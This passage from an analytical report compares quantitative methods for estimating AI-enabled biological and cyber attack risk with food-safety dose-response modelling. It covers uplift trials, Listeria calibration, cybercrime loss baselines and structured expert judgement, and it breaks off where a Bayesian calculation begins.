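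The result also depends on which participants are counted. Among all 153, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at the routine task, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The second comparison is closer to the case of a determined attacker, but it is no longer fully randomized, because access to AI could affect who attends that many sessions.

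#### Why use did not predict success

Participants in the AI group each used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much participants used the AI and whether they succeeded at the routine task, the only one with enough successes to analyse. They see this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship.

The finding is weaker than it sounds because the participants chose how much to use AI, whereas researchers in a feeding trial set each volunteer's dose. Suppose half the participants learn quickly and succeed 80% of the time with light AI use. The other half struggle, and succeed 30% of the time with light use and 50% with heavy use. If only the strugglers use AI heavily, heavy users will succeed 50% of the time and light users 80%, even though heavy use raised the strugglers' chances by 20 points. The bias could also make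 AI look more helpful than it is, if the keenest participants both asked it more questions and worked harder in the laboratory.

The estimate is also imprecise. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Starting from the AI group's success rate of 69%, that much extra use could mean a rate anywhere from 61% to 86%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and most of the group succeeded at the task it covers. A proper dose-response test would randomly assign different allowances, such as no AI, twenty questions a day and unlimited use.

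### Ten points or a doubling

Although the trial found no significant effect, it does tell against a large one. The standard error of the difference between the two completion rates, by the usual normal approximation, is

√(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. The observed difference was −1.4 points, so the 95% interval is −1.4 ± 7.5, or about −9 to +6 points. Hong and colleagues use a method better suited to small counts and get −9.9 to +6.9. Either interval excludes a gain of ten points, the size of gain in Righetti's scenario, at least for these models and tasks and a period of eight weeks.

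The same data can't exclude a doubling, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. The completion rate without AI is also uncertain. If the true rate were 3%, a doubling would add only three percentage points, well within the interval for the difference.

The next table shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the conventional 5% significance level.

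| Success rate without AI | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a rise of ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 290 |
| 5% | 430 | 140 |
| 1% | 2,300 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 75 |

As success without AI becomes rarer, a ten-percentage-point rise in the success rate gets easier to detect, because even a few extra successes stand out when almost nobody succeeds otherwise. A doubling gets much harder to detect because it adds hardly any successes.

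Active Site had about half of the 140 people per group it would have needed to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 15%. It could exclude a ten-point rise partly because the AI group happened to do slightly worse. If eight people in the AI group had finished instead of four, the interval would have extended to about +13 points.

Excluding a ten-point rise is much more reassuring about tasks that several people in a hundred can already do than about an attack that almost nobody can complete. Suppose one would-be attacker in a thousand succeeds without AI. Applying the trial's highest plausible ratio would raise that success rate from 0.1% to 0.26%, while applying its highest plausible difference would raise it to about 7%. The trial's data cannot establish which quantity would stay the same in a population with a much lower baseline. An estimator who carries over either one is therefore choosing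 a curve, much as a food safety assessor does when extending results from high doses to low ones.

Larger trials would help, but not enough to detect changes in the rarest outcomes. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 3,000 people would cost $37 million, though the true cost would probably be lower because most of the spending was on fixed costs. Even with 1,500 people in each group, a trial could not reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Trials are also slow, and four new frontier models came out while this one was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model.

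### High doses and easier tasks

Feeding trials make a rare outcome common by raising the dose. AI researchers do something similar when they remove a model's safeguards, give people several models at once and train them to use AI. This is useful for safety because if people fail even with the most help available, those with less help will probably fail too. But Active Site did all of these things and only four people finished. AI researchers can't raise the dose a thousandfold, as microbiologists can, because they can't offer more help than the best current models provide.

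Researchers could recruit more skilled participants, who would succeed more often. METR calls for trials with teams of experts but expects these trials to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Researchers could also give different groups weaker and stronger models, which would provide several points on a curve instead of two. According to METR, adding a model is straightforward once a trial has its participants, though each extra group would still need enough people to produce some successes.

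Most AI researchers have instead made success more common by choosing easier tasks or counting partial progress. The trial by Zhang and colleagues had only 57 novices, but it found a clear effect on computer-based problems, with a ratio of 4.16 and an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, because the effect was large and participants answered many of the questions correctly. Ten participants also alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. Gains on computer-based problems may not carry over to laboratory work.

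Partial progress on a real task is closer to the outcome of interest. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, recorded which segments of an experiment its novices completed. Active Site set a milestone late in each task. Reaching these milestones corresponds to infection in a feeding trial, and completing the task corresponds to illness.

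Food safety assessors estimate illness from infection by multiplying by a constant such as 29/89. Estimating task completion from a milestone in the same way is risky in an AI trial, because AI may help more with the early part of a task than with the end. In the second task of the core sequence, 28.6% of the AI group reached the milestone, compared with 23.7% of the internet group, but only about 16% of the AI group completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. Of the people who reached the milestone, 12 of 22 in the AI group and 14 of 18 in the internet group finished. Groups this small could differ that much by chance, but someone who measured only the milestone would have reported a gain from AI, while the completion rate was slightly lower with AI.

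In the protocol trial with Mythos Preview, converting the average number of critical failures into the chance of a flawless protocol depends heavily on assumptions. Suppose each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent of the others. A person who averages 6.6 failures would then write a flawless protocol about 0.03% of the time, and one who averages 4.3 would do so about 0.7% of the time. At an average of 1.8, below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable, the chance would be 15%. Under these assumptions, reducing the number of failures by about a third multiplies the chance of a flawless protocol by more than 25, but a trial with 12 people would almost certainly miss that increase. If everyone fails at the same hard step, however, the chance stays at zero no matter how many other mistakes the model prevents.

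AI researchers therefore have to measure how often a milestone leads to a finished task, and that requires some people to finish.

Causing harm takes much more than completing a laboratory task. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift.

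## How far do results from stand-ins carry over to real attackers?

A stand-in is a subject, organism or task that researchers study in place of the one they care about, such as mice for people in food safety or students for attackers in AI research. Results from a stand-in can show how a response changes with the dose and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common the response is. For the bacterium Listeria, a curve taken directly from mice would have overestimated human deaths more than a millionfold, so assessors corrected it by matching it to recorded deaths. There are enough records of cybercrime to make a rough correction of this kind, but not enough of biological attacks.

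### From mice to people

Listeria causes listeriosis, a rare disease that kills 20% to 30% of patients and mostly strikes the old, the newborn and people with weak immune systems. Nobody has run a feeding trial, because it could kill the volunteers. In 2003 a joint team from the US Food and Drug Administration and the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FDA/FSIS) built a dose-response curve from other data. The team took the curve's shape (how steeply deaths rise with the dose) from mice and its position (which doses are deadly) from records of human illness.

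The mouse data came from three experiments with a single strain of Listeria. The team modelled deaths rather than infections because deaths are comparable between mice and hospital records, whereas researchers had detected the mouse infections by searching organs with methods too sensitive for routine use on patients. The choice made a large difference to the shape of the dose-response curve, since infections rose slowly with the dose and deaths rose very sharply.

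Some outcomes had no stand-in. Infected mice did not have stillbirths, so the team estimated deaths before birth from Los Angeles County records, in which deaths before and after birth totaled 2.5 times the number of newborn deaths.

The team fitted six equations to the mouse deaths and kept the best five. It then gave each of the five a probability weight, so that the stated uncertainty included the differences between them. The exponential model received 36% of the weight, and the others received between 14% and 18% each.

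Strains of Listeria differed far more than the equations did. In earlier studies, researchers had injected 26 strains into healthy mice, and the dose that killed half the animals ranged from about 370 bacteria to five billion, a more than ten-millionfold spread. Neither the type of strain nor whether it came from food or a patient clearly explained the differences. Most of the strains came from patients, so they may be more virulent than those in ordinary food, but some may have weakened over years of growth in laboratories. FDA/FSIS assumed that strains vary as much in people as in mice and that the dose-response curve has the same shape for every strain.

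### The scaling factor

A few tens of thousands of bacteria killed half the mice, and data on food contamination suggested that people swallow that many fairly often. Yet very few people die of listeriosis, so the team concluded that people are much harder to kill than laboratory mice. It added a scaling factor that moved the curve towards higher doses until predicted deaths roughly matched recorded deaths.

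The median shift was a factor of about a billion for newborns (whose mothers had eaten the food), 250 billion for people aged 60 and over, and six trillion for everyone else. These factors are much larger than the millionfold overestimate, probably because the mouse curve is flat at the top. A thousand times the deadly dose kills no more mice than ten times the deadly dose, so the curve has to move a long way before the predicted deaths start to fall.

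After scaling, a serving with ten billion bacteria, about the most that food can hold, would kill roughly one in 26,000 older people and one in 770,000 people in the middle age group. These figures are very uncertain, and the estimates for the middle group range from one in 6,700 to less than one in ten trillion.

The scaling factor covers every difference between laboratory mice and people eating contaminated food. For example, people may have built up immunity from earlier meals, or fat in the food may change how many bacteria survive the stomach. The factor also includes any error in the estimate of how much Listeria people eat. Researchers would not have predicted its size, or even its direction, from biology alone. Mice lack the human form of a gut protein that Listeria attaches to, and mice engineered to carry it are easier to infect by mouth. This suggests that ordinary mice should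 be less vulnerable than people.

The mouse data also contributed less than the method suggests. FAO/WHO's *Risk assessment of Listeria monocytogenes in ready-to-eat foods* (2004) reviewed a draft of the American assessment and found that the shape of the mouse curve had little influence on the final curve. Most of the information about human risk came from the human records.

### Calibration to case counts

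For their own estimate, FAO/WHO left out the mice. They used the exponential model and chose r, the chance that a single bacterium causes listeriosis, by calibration to case counts, which means adjusting a model until its predictions match the number of cases recorded in the population. At low doses the risk per serving is close to r times the dose, so adding up all the servings that people eat in a year gives

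cases per year ≈ r × total number of bacteria eaten per year

The United States had about 2,100 cases of listeriosis a year among people with increased susceptibility. If those people together ate 2,000 trillion Listeria a year, r would be about one in a trillion, which is close to the value that FAO/WHO adopted. But the case count determines only the product of r and the number of Listeria eaten, so if they really ate a hundredth as many, r would be a hundred times higher.

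Exposure is hard to estimate because most of the bacteria are in a few heavily contaminated servings, which surveys usually miss. FAO/WHO had to assume a maximum number of bacteria per serving. Lowering it from about 30 billion to 30 million raised r about thirtyfold. Even with the lower maximum, servings with at least 300,000 bacteria caused over 99% of the predicted cases.

An error in r does little harm as long as the model keeps the exposure estimates used to calibrate it. If assessors overestimate exposure a hundredfold, r will be a hundred times too low, and the two errors cancel in the predicted number of cases. FDA/FSIS accordingly used the same assumptions about bacterial growth to fit the curve and to compare foods. The errors may no longer cancel when r is reused with different exposure estimates. *A Quantitative Risk Assessment Model for Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat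 Cantaloupe* (2025) combines the FAO/WHO value with new estimates of the bacteria in melon. If that r is a hundred times too low, the estimated risk from melon will be too low by the same factor, unless the new exposure estimates are also a hundred times too high.

Calibrating a model to the case count also means that the count can no longer test it, because the model will match whether or not its assumptions are right. FAO and WHO therefore suggest setting aside some of the data for an independent check. Another country's records can also provide one. Two Swedish researchers took a value of r that others had calibrated to German cases, applied it to Swedish consumption of smoked fish, and predicted 168 cases a year, while Sweden recorded 37. A competing model not calibrated to case counts predicted 95,000.

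### Outbreaks with a known dose

Outbreaks give a more direct check when investigators can estimate both how many people ate the food and how many bacteria it contained. FAO/WHO calculated an r of about three in ten million from an outbreak in 1998 and 1999, in which contaminated butter infected patients at a Finnish hospital. *Infectious Dose of Listeria monocytogenes in Outbreak Linked to Ice Cream* (2016) reports an r of 1.2 to 5.5 in ten million for susceptible people in an American outbreak. These values are more than 100,000 times the calibrated one.

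Much of the gap probably reflects real differences between people. The Finnish patients had blood diseases or organ transplants, while the calibrated value is an average over a far larger group, 15% to 20% of the population. *Listeria monocytogenes contamination of ready‐to‐eat foods and the risk for human health*, a European assessment, used a newer model to compare the ice cream outbreak with values based on epidemiological data, and still found a gap of almost a hundredfold. An unusually virulent strain or a bias in the outbreak investigation could explain that gap. Estimates of r also vary between outbreaks. A 1985 outbreak among pregnant women who ate contaminated cheese gave an r only about 25 times the calibrated value.

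In their current manual, FAO and WHO note that newer outbreak and animal data suggest "much higher r-values" than calibration gave, and that the method relied on many untested assumptions. One response is to stop using a single value for such a mixed group. *Updated Parameters for Listeria monocytogenes Dose–Response Model Considering Pathogen Virulence* (2024) accounts for the strain's virulence and the consumer's age and sex.

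The dose estimated from the Finnish outbreak depends heavily on which population it describes. Among the 234 vulnerable patients thought to have eaten the butter, a dose of about a million bacteria would make half seriously ill. If all 5.2 million people in Finland had eaten it and only the same patients had fallen ill, that dose would be about 100 billion. Similarly, the success rate in a trial with students may be far from the rate among the few people who would attempt an attack.

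### Students, harmless tasks and benchmarks

AI trials often combine several stand-ins, using students in place of attackers, harmless tasks in place of harmful ones, and benchmarks in place of practical work. Each substitution can bias the result in either direction. An attacker may be more persistent than a student, but must work in secret and find equipment that a trial would supply. A harmless task may not trigger an AI model's safety filters, so a trial could overstate the model's help to an attacker. But the filters may make little difference in practice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used questions with possible harmful applications, 89.6% of the participants with LLMs showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

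Ten of the study's 57 novices worked both with and without LLMs. They had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, and worked on longer problems. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. The table gives average scores for some of them.

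| Task | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Part of a coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology problem, with a key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Across all the benchmarks, LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5. The published figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct answer with LLMs by the odds without them.

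The long virology problem was the only benchmark without a gain. The researchers suspect this is because they gave both groups the scientific paper that the task relied on, which removed the need to search for information, something LLMs do well. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If the researchers are right, LLMs may help less when an attacker already has the right documents and the remaining difficulty is practical.

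Active Site's laboratory trial fits that explanation. It used AI models from about the same period and found, at best, a weak and uncertain gain. The two studies also had different participants and tasks, so practical skill may not explain the whole difference in results. But someone who had seen only the benchmark results would have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory.

Testing a model alone is even further removed from a real attack than testing people who use it. On a set of molecular biology questions, LLMs alone scored 49.2%, while novices using LLMs scored 25.3%. But on a set of very hard general questions, novices using LLMs scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. A company that tests only the model could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a person would achieve with it.

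Researchers could try to estimate a scaling factor that converts benchmark gains into laboratory gains. They would need both kinds of result for many AI models, and these two studies provide roughly one such pair. The factor would also go out of date, because a new AI model might improve more at practical advice than at test questions, or the reverse, whereas laboratory mice change little from one decade to the next.

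Even a perfect laboratory trial would not show how much AI helps a different group of people. If AI adds ten percentage points to the chance of success at each step of the earlier five-step attack, students who start at 60% per step would go from 7.8% to 16.8% for the whole attack, a gain of nine points and a ratio of 2.2. Attackers working in secret with poor equipment might start at 30% per step and would go from 0.24% to 1.0%, a gain of 0.8 points and a ratio of 4.2. The student trial would therefore overstate the gain in percentage points for these attackers and understate the ratio.

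### What the record of attacks can show

For Listeria, researchers used records of human cases to correct an error that no further work on mice would have revealed. Records of real attacks could help correct errors in AI trials too, but they have the same weakness as case counts, because they give only the product of the number of attempts and the chance of success.

Suppose one attack succeeds every five years. That could result from 200 attempts a year with a 0.1% chance of success each, or from two attempts a year with a 10% chance each. If AI doubles the chance of success, both cases lead to two successes every five years. If AI instead adds ten percentage points to the chance, the first case leads to about 20 successes a year and the second to two every five years. An estimator can therefore apply a risk ratio to the recorded number of successes without knowing the number of attempts,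 but needs the number of attempts to apply a risk difference.

Food safety assessors can narrow down exposure by sampling food, but nobody can take a random sample of secret attempts at an attack. Police records of foiled plots give only a minimum count, because they miss attackers who gave up or failed unnoticed.

When no attack has succeeded, the record gives only an upper limit on the rate. By the rule of three, 30 years without an event are compatible with a rate of up to 3/30, or about 10% a year. Righetti's baseline for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% a year, almost 70 times lower. At that rate, the chance of 30 years without an event is 96%. At 1% a year, roughly his estimate with AI, it is still 74%. The record therefore cannot confirm his baseline or distinguish it from a risk several times higher.

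Waiting for more data would not help much, because ruling out a risk of 1% a year would take about 300 years without an attack, and ruling out 0.15% would take about 2,000. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, but the estimate is meant to show how AI changes it. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical safety threshold for biological attacks with the same method they used for cybercrime, and concluded that the evidence was too limited.

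### Cybercrime and missing reports

Cybercrime happens often enough to leave a record. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 per complaint. Anterola and colleagues treat the reported losses as a minimum and start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

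The global estimate is about 30 times the FBI's figure, but the two cover different things, so the ratio doesn't measure what share of losses victims report. The FBI counts losses reported to one American agency. The global estimate also includes the cost of responding to attacks and defending against them, though it leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. It draws on a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, both scaled up to the world, and on global spending on cybersecurity.

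Food safety assessors correct for uncounted cases in separate steps. Between 1997 and 2000, an American surveillance network recorded 345 cases of listeriosis in areas that held between 6% and 11% of the population. FDA/FSIS scaled the count up to the whole country and then doubled it, assuming that one case in two receives medical attention. This gave an estimate of about 2,080 cases a year, including 390 deaths. The multiplier is only two because listeriosis is usually severe. A milder illness would need a larger multiplier because more people recover without seeing a doctor.

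Estimates of cybercrime could likewise use separate multipliers for different types of attack. A company knows it has been attacked when its computers stop working, but it may never find out that an intruder has copied its files. Using a single multiplier for both would distort the estimated mix of attacks as well as the total. Surveys that ask victims what they lost and whether they reported it could supply some of these multipliers, but not for attacks that nobody noticed.

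The size of the baseline affects how strong the safeguards on an AI model need to be. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Mythos Preview, with public access, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, based on the central baseline estimate of $500 billion. If the average damage per attack changed and nothing else did, the added harm would change in proportion to the baseline. The table applies this proportion to each figure, and its last column gives the exposure, as a share of the public level, that would keep the added harm below $1 billion a year.

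| Baseline for yearly harm | Amount | Added harm with AI | Exposure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion | $2.3 billion | 44% |
| Low end of the global estimate | $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Central global estimate | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| High end of the global estimate | $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |

Even with the FBI figure, which is certainly too low for the world as a whole, the estimated added harm exceeds the limit. So if the other assumptions hold, some safeguards are justified however much cybercrime goes unreported. But a company that relied on reported losses might conclude that cutting exposure by a little more than half was enough, when under the central estimate it would need to cut exposure by more than 98%.

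## How should expert judgement fill the gaps in the data?

Assessors have to ask specialists for some of the numbers in a risk model because neither trials nor records provide them. The answers are most useful when the specialists give a range as well as a best guess, and when assessors have tested those specialists on questions with known answers. Food safety scientists have run such tests on a large scale, while researchers who study AI misuse have only begun to run them.

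In 1996, Farber and colleagues published a dose-response model for Listeria that used a flexible three-parameter equation, with separate versions for susceptible people and for everyone else. They assumed the doses that would make 10% and 90% of people ill. The FDA/FSIS team, which later compared the published Listeria models, said these doses might have been based on data, but Farber and colleagues had not explained how. The team listed the model's empirical basis as "Subjective". If both doses were a hundred times too low, every dose on the curve would be too low by the same factor, and readers would have no way to find the mistake.

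The missing explanation was more of a fault than the use of judgement. Anterola and colleagues also chose many of the values in their cybercrime model themselves, but they say so, and they want to replace those values with estimates from structured expert panels. A reader who disagrees with a value can change it and see how the result changes.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, set out a method in 1991 that gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Assessors first write calibration questions whose answers they know, or soon will, but the experts do not. In a study of foodborne disease, for example, interviewers asked how many laboratory-confirmed Campylobacter infections per 100,000 people the European Union would report for 2012. Each expert answers with a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and a 5th and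 a 95th percentile, which bound a 90% range.

Assessors then score each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below their 5th percentile, 45% between it and their median, 45% between their median and their 95th percentile, and 5% above that. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from these proportions at least as much as this expert did. Informativeness measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, because very wide ranges are rarely wrong but not much help.

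An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Assessors give no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff that gives the panel as a whole the best score. The experts then answer the questions of interest in the same format, and assessors take a weighted average of their probability distributions.

The table shows an invented panel that has answered ten calibration questions.

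| Expert | True answers outside the 90% range | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 77% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 23% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 0.6% |

(The accuracy scores use the standard chi-square approximation and assume that the true answers fall evenly above and below the expert's medians.)

Expert B is twice as informative as expert A but gets less than a third of A's weight. Expert C gives the narrowest ranges and gets almost no weight. Accuracy scores can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds, while informativeness scores differ by only a factor of a few, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

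### The World Health Organization's panels

WHO needed to know what share of each disease comes from food and what share from water, soil, animals or other people, but few countries have the data. Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, describe how WHO approached 299 potential experts and got usable answers from 72. Interviewers asked each expert ten to twelve calibration questions by telephone, which the experts had to answer without looking anything up. They then had four weeks to answer the real questions and could consult any source. They estimated, for example, that food causes 76% of Campylobacter infections in the European countries with the lowest mortality, with a 95% range from 44% to 93%.

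Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, examined how well the experts had performed. WHO had grouped the 72 experts into 134 overlapping panels averaging 13 people each. Only four experts had an accuracy score above 5%, the usual cutoff in statistical tests, compared with 29% of experts in other studies that used Cooke's method. The evaluators think this was probably because the interviews were remote and neither the experts nor the interviewers had used the method before. Experts who gave narrower ranges also tended to be less accurate.

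A plain average of all the experts on a panel had acceptable accuracy, even though most of the experts individually did not. If one expert says 10% to 20% and another says 60% to 70%, their average covers both ranges, so it is more likely to include the truth. But it is also much vaguer. Average informativeness fell from 1.56 for individuals to about 0.5 for plain averages. With Cooke's weights, average informativeness was 1.14, and only one of 112 distinct panels fell below the 5% level for accuracy.

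On the combined score, Cooke's weights beat the plain average in 69% of the panels according to Aspinall and colleagues, or 62% according to Hald and colleagues. In other recent studies the figure was 97%. All of these comparisons favour the weights somewhat, because the same questions both set the weights and test the result. A fairer test would hold back some questions from the weighting. Aspinall and colleagues cite earlier work in which the weights also did better on that kind of test, but they could not run it on the WHO data. Cooke is an author of both WHO papers.

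WHO repeated the exercise for its 2026 estimates, with 160 experts and more training. *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026* (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026) reports that every panel had 13 calibration questions, and that experts could first try practice questions and see how often their ranges contained the answer. Even so, only 213 of the 632 combinations of hazard and region had the required minimum of four experts. For nearly all the others, the researchers used answers from elsewhere in the same region or from economically similar countries.

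Good scores on calibration questions also don't guarantee sensible answers to the real ones. *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways* (Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialist groups reviewed the results for 29 hazards and endorsed 26. The experts' answers about Toxoplasma gondii contradicted the parasite's life cycle, so WHO replaced them with figures from the earlier study, which also came from an expert panel.

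Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden* that the hazards they studied caused 2.56 billion illnesses in 2021, 866 million of them through food. They took the share due to food mainly from the expert panels, so the 866 million figure depends heavily on the panels' judgements.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts study the question and privately give their lowest plausible value, highest plausible value and best estimate. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* used the four-step version, in which experts also state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. A facilitator combines the answers and shows them to the group, which discusses why they differ. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the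 facilitator combines these into the final result, usually by taking a plain average.

The experts do not have to agree. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* used the protocol to rank emerging technologies and kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that group pressure would not distort them.

Discussion can clear up misunderstandings that weighting the experts' answers would leave in place. Suppose one expert counts every fraudulent email as an attempted attack and another counts only break-ins to a company's network. Their estimates of the number of attempts could differ a thousandfold even if they agree on all the facts. Cooke's method would average the two answers, while a discussion would probably expose the misunderstanding. But a persuasive member can mislead the group, and the estimates experts give after a discussion are no longer independent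 of each other. The protocol's developers report, in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, that it has helped groups predict accurately which research findings other scientists would be able to replicate. Those predictions were checked against known results, but scientists are more familiar with replication than with the behaviour of criminals.

Nothing prevents assessors from using both methods together, with calibration questions before the first round and Cooke's weights after the second.

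### People and language models as estimators of cyber risk

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, use a version of the IDEA protocol to draw their curves linking benchmark scores to attacks. For each benchmark task, every expert gives a most likely value and a range for each term of the risk equation. In an invented example, an expert might say that a criminal group gets into a company's network 30% of the time without AI, 35% of the time with a model that solves an easy task, and 50% of the time with one that solves the hardest. The modellers can then use a new AI model's benchmark score to estimate the risk it poses, without consulting the experts again.

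*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine kinds of attack but uses a human panel for only one. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, and the estimates for harder tasks matter most for future models.

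To cover all nine kinds of attack, the researchers had language models play different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the attack that human experts had also assessed, the language models gave similar probabilities but often predicted less uplift in the quantities, and therefore a lower total risk. This gap grew with the difficulty of the task. The language models' ranges were also narrower than the human experts'.

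Language models made it practical to produce the many hundreds of numbers that such a study needs. The estimated uplift was largest for gaining access to a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage, which is a reasonable hypothesis to test. The models' answers were similar to those of nine experts on one kind of attack, but this shows only that language models can reproduce expert opinion there, and the experts may be wrong. The narrow ranges are a bad sign because the WHO experts with the narrowest ranges tended to be the least accurate. Different personas of one language model share the same training, so ten personas are not equivalent to ten people.

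Calibration questions would help, but a language model may have read the answers during training. Researchers would need to ask about events that happened after the training data ends, or about unpublished results.

### Reviewers who have seen the author's figures

Righetti had six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) review his model of biological attacks and give their own values for its parameters and results. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker was 0.1% without the AI capabilities in his scenario and 0.6% with them. His own estimates were 0.15% and 1.0%.

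These similar figures are weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be. The reviewers were commenting on his report, and people who see a number before estimating tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If every reviewer had read his figure of 1.0% and moved halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale, their median of 0.6% would correspond to an unprompted view of 0.36%. They also used his six parameters, so if the model omits something important, all twelve estimates omit it.

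Averaging expert estimates helps less when the experts share errors. If the errors of n experts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging those of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With 11 reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8 independent experts. The review is still useful because 11 informed people could have rejected the figures and did not. It should count as a check on whether the estimate is reasonable, and only slightly as new evidence about the risk.

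WHO's second study had a similar weakness, because Nane and colleagues showed the experts the previous panel's results. The new experts did not simply repeat those results. According to Pires and colleagues, the share due to food went up for 148 combinations of hazard and region and down for 120. But where the two studies agree, the second does not independently confirm the first. The organisers could have asked for estimates before and after showing the old results, to measure how much the experts changed their estimates.

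The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger group for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The question was about an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Righetti counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, but only those started by a lone attacker, so the two sets of figures should not match exactly. Both groups expect the AI abilities in question to multiply the risk by five to seven. Righetti thanks the institute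 for helping to run a forecasting survey, so the two estimates may not be fully independent.

### Forecasts made before a trial

Researchers can score forecasts of a trial's results within months, but they can't score forecasts of a rare epidemic soon enough to be useful. Before Active Site had results from its laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks.

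| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, the ratio between their two median forecasts was the closest to the actual ratio, so weighting people by accuracy would have ranked the groups differently depending on whether accuracy was measured on the success rates or on their ratio. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

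The institute scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, about as many as a WHO panel answered. The most accurate fifth were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. The questions are a weaker test than WHO's because they all concern one trial, so a person who overestimated the novices would have got many of them wrong for the same reason.

The institute also asked about the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents. The 15 most accurate people gave a median of 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group. Selecting for accuracy changed the median by less than a factor of two, while the middle half of the whole group's answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

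Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, which the institute regards as a growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the results, so some may just have moved towards the group. When they predicted the AI group's success rate in a repeat of the trial in 2026, the middle half of their answers lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77 novices.

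### Combining a prior with a trial

Estimators can combine judgement and data with Bayes' rule. They express their initial beliefs as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then update it with the result of a trial. The calculation below is this report's own and uses the Active Site result.

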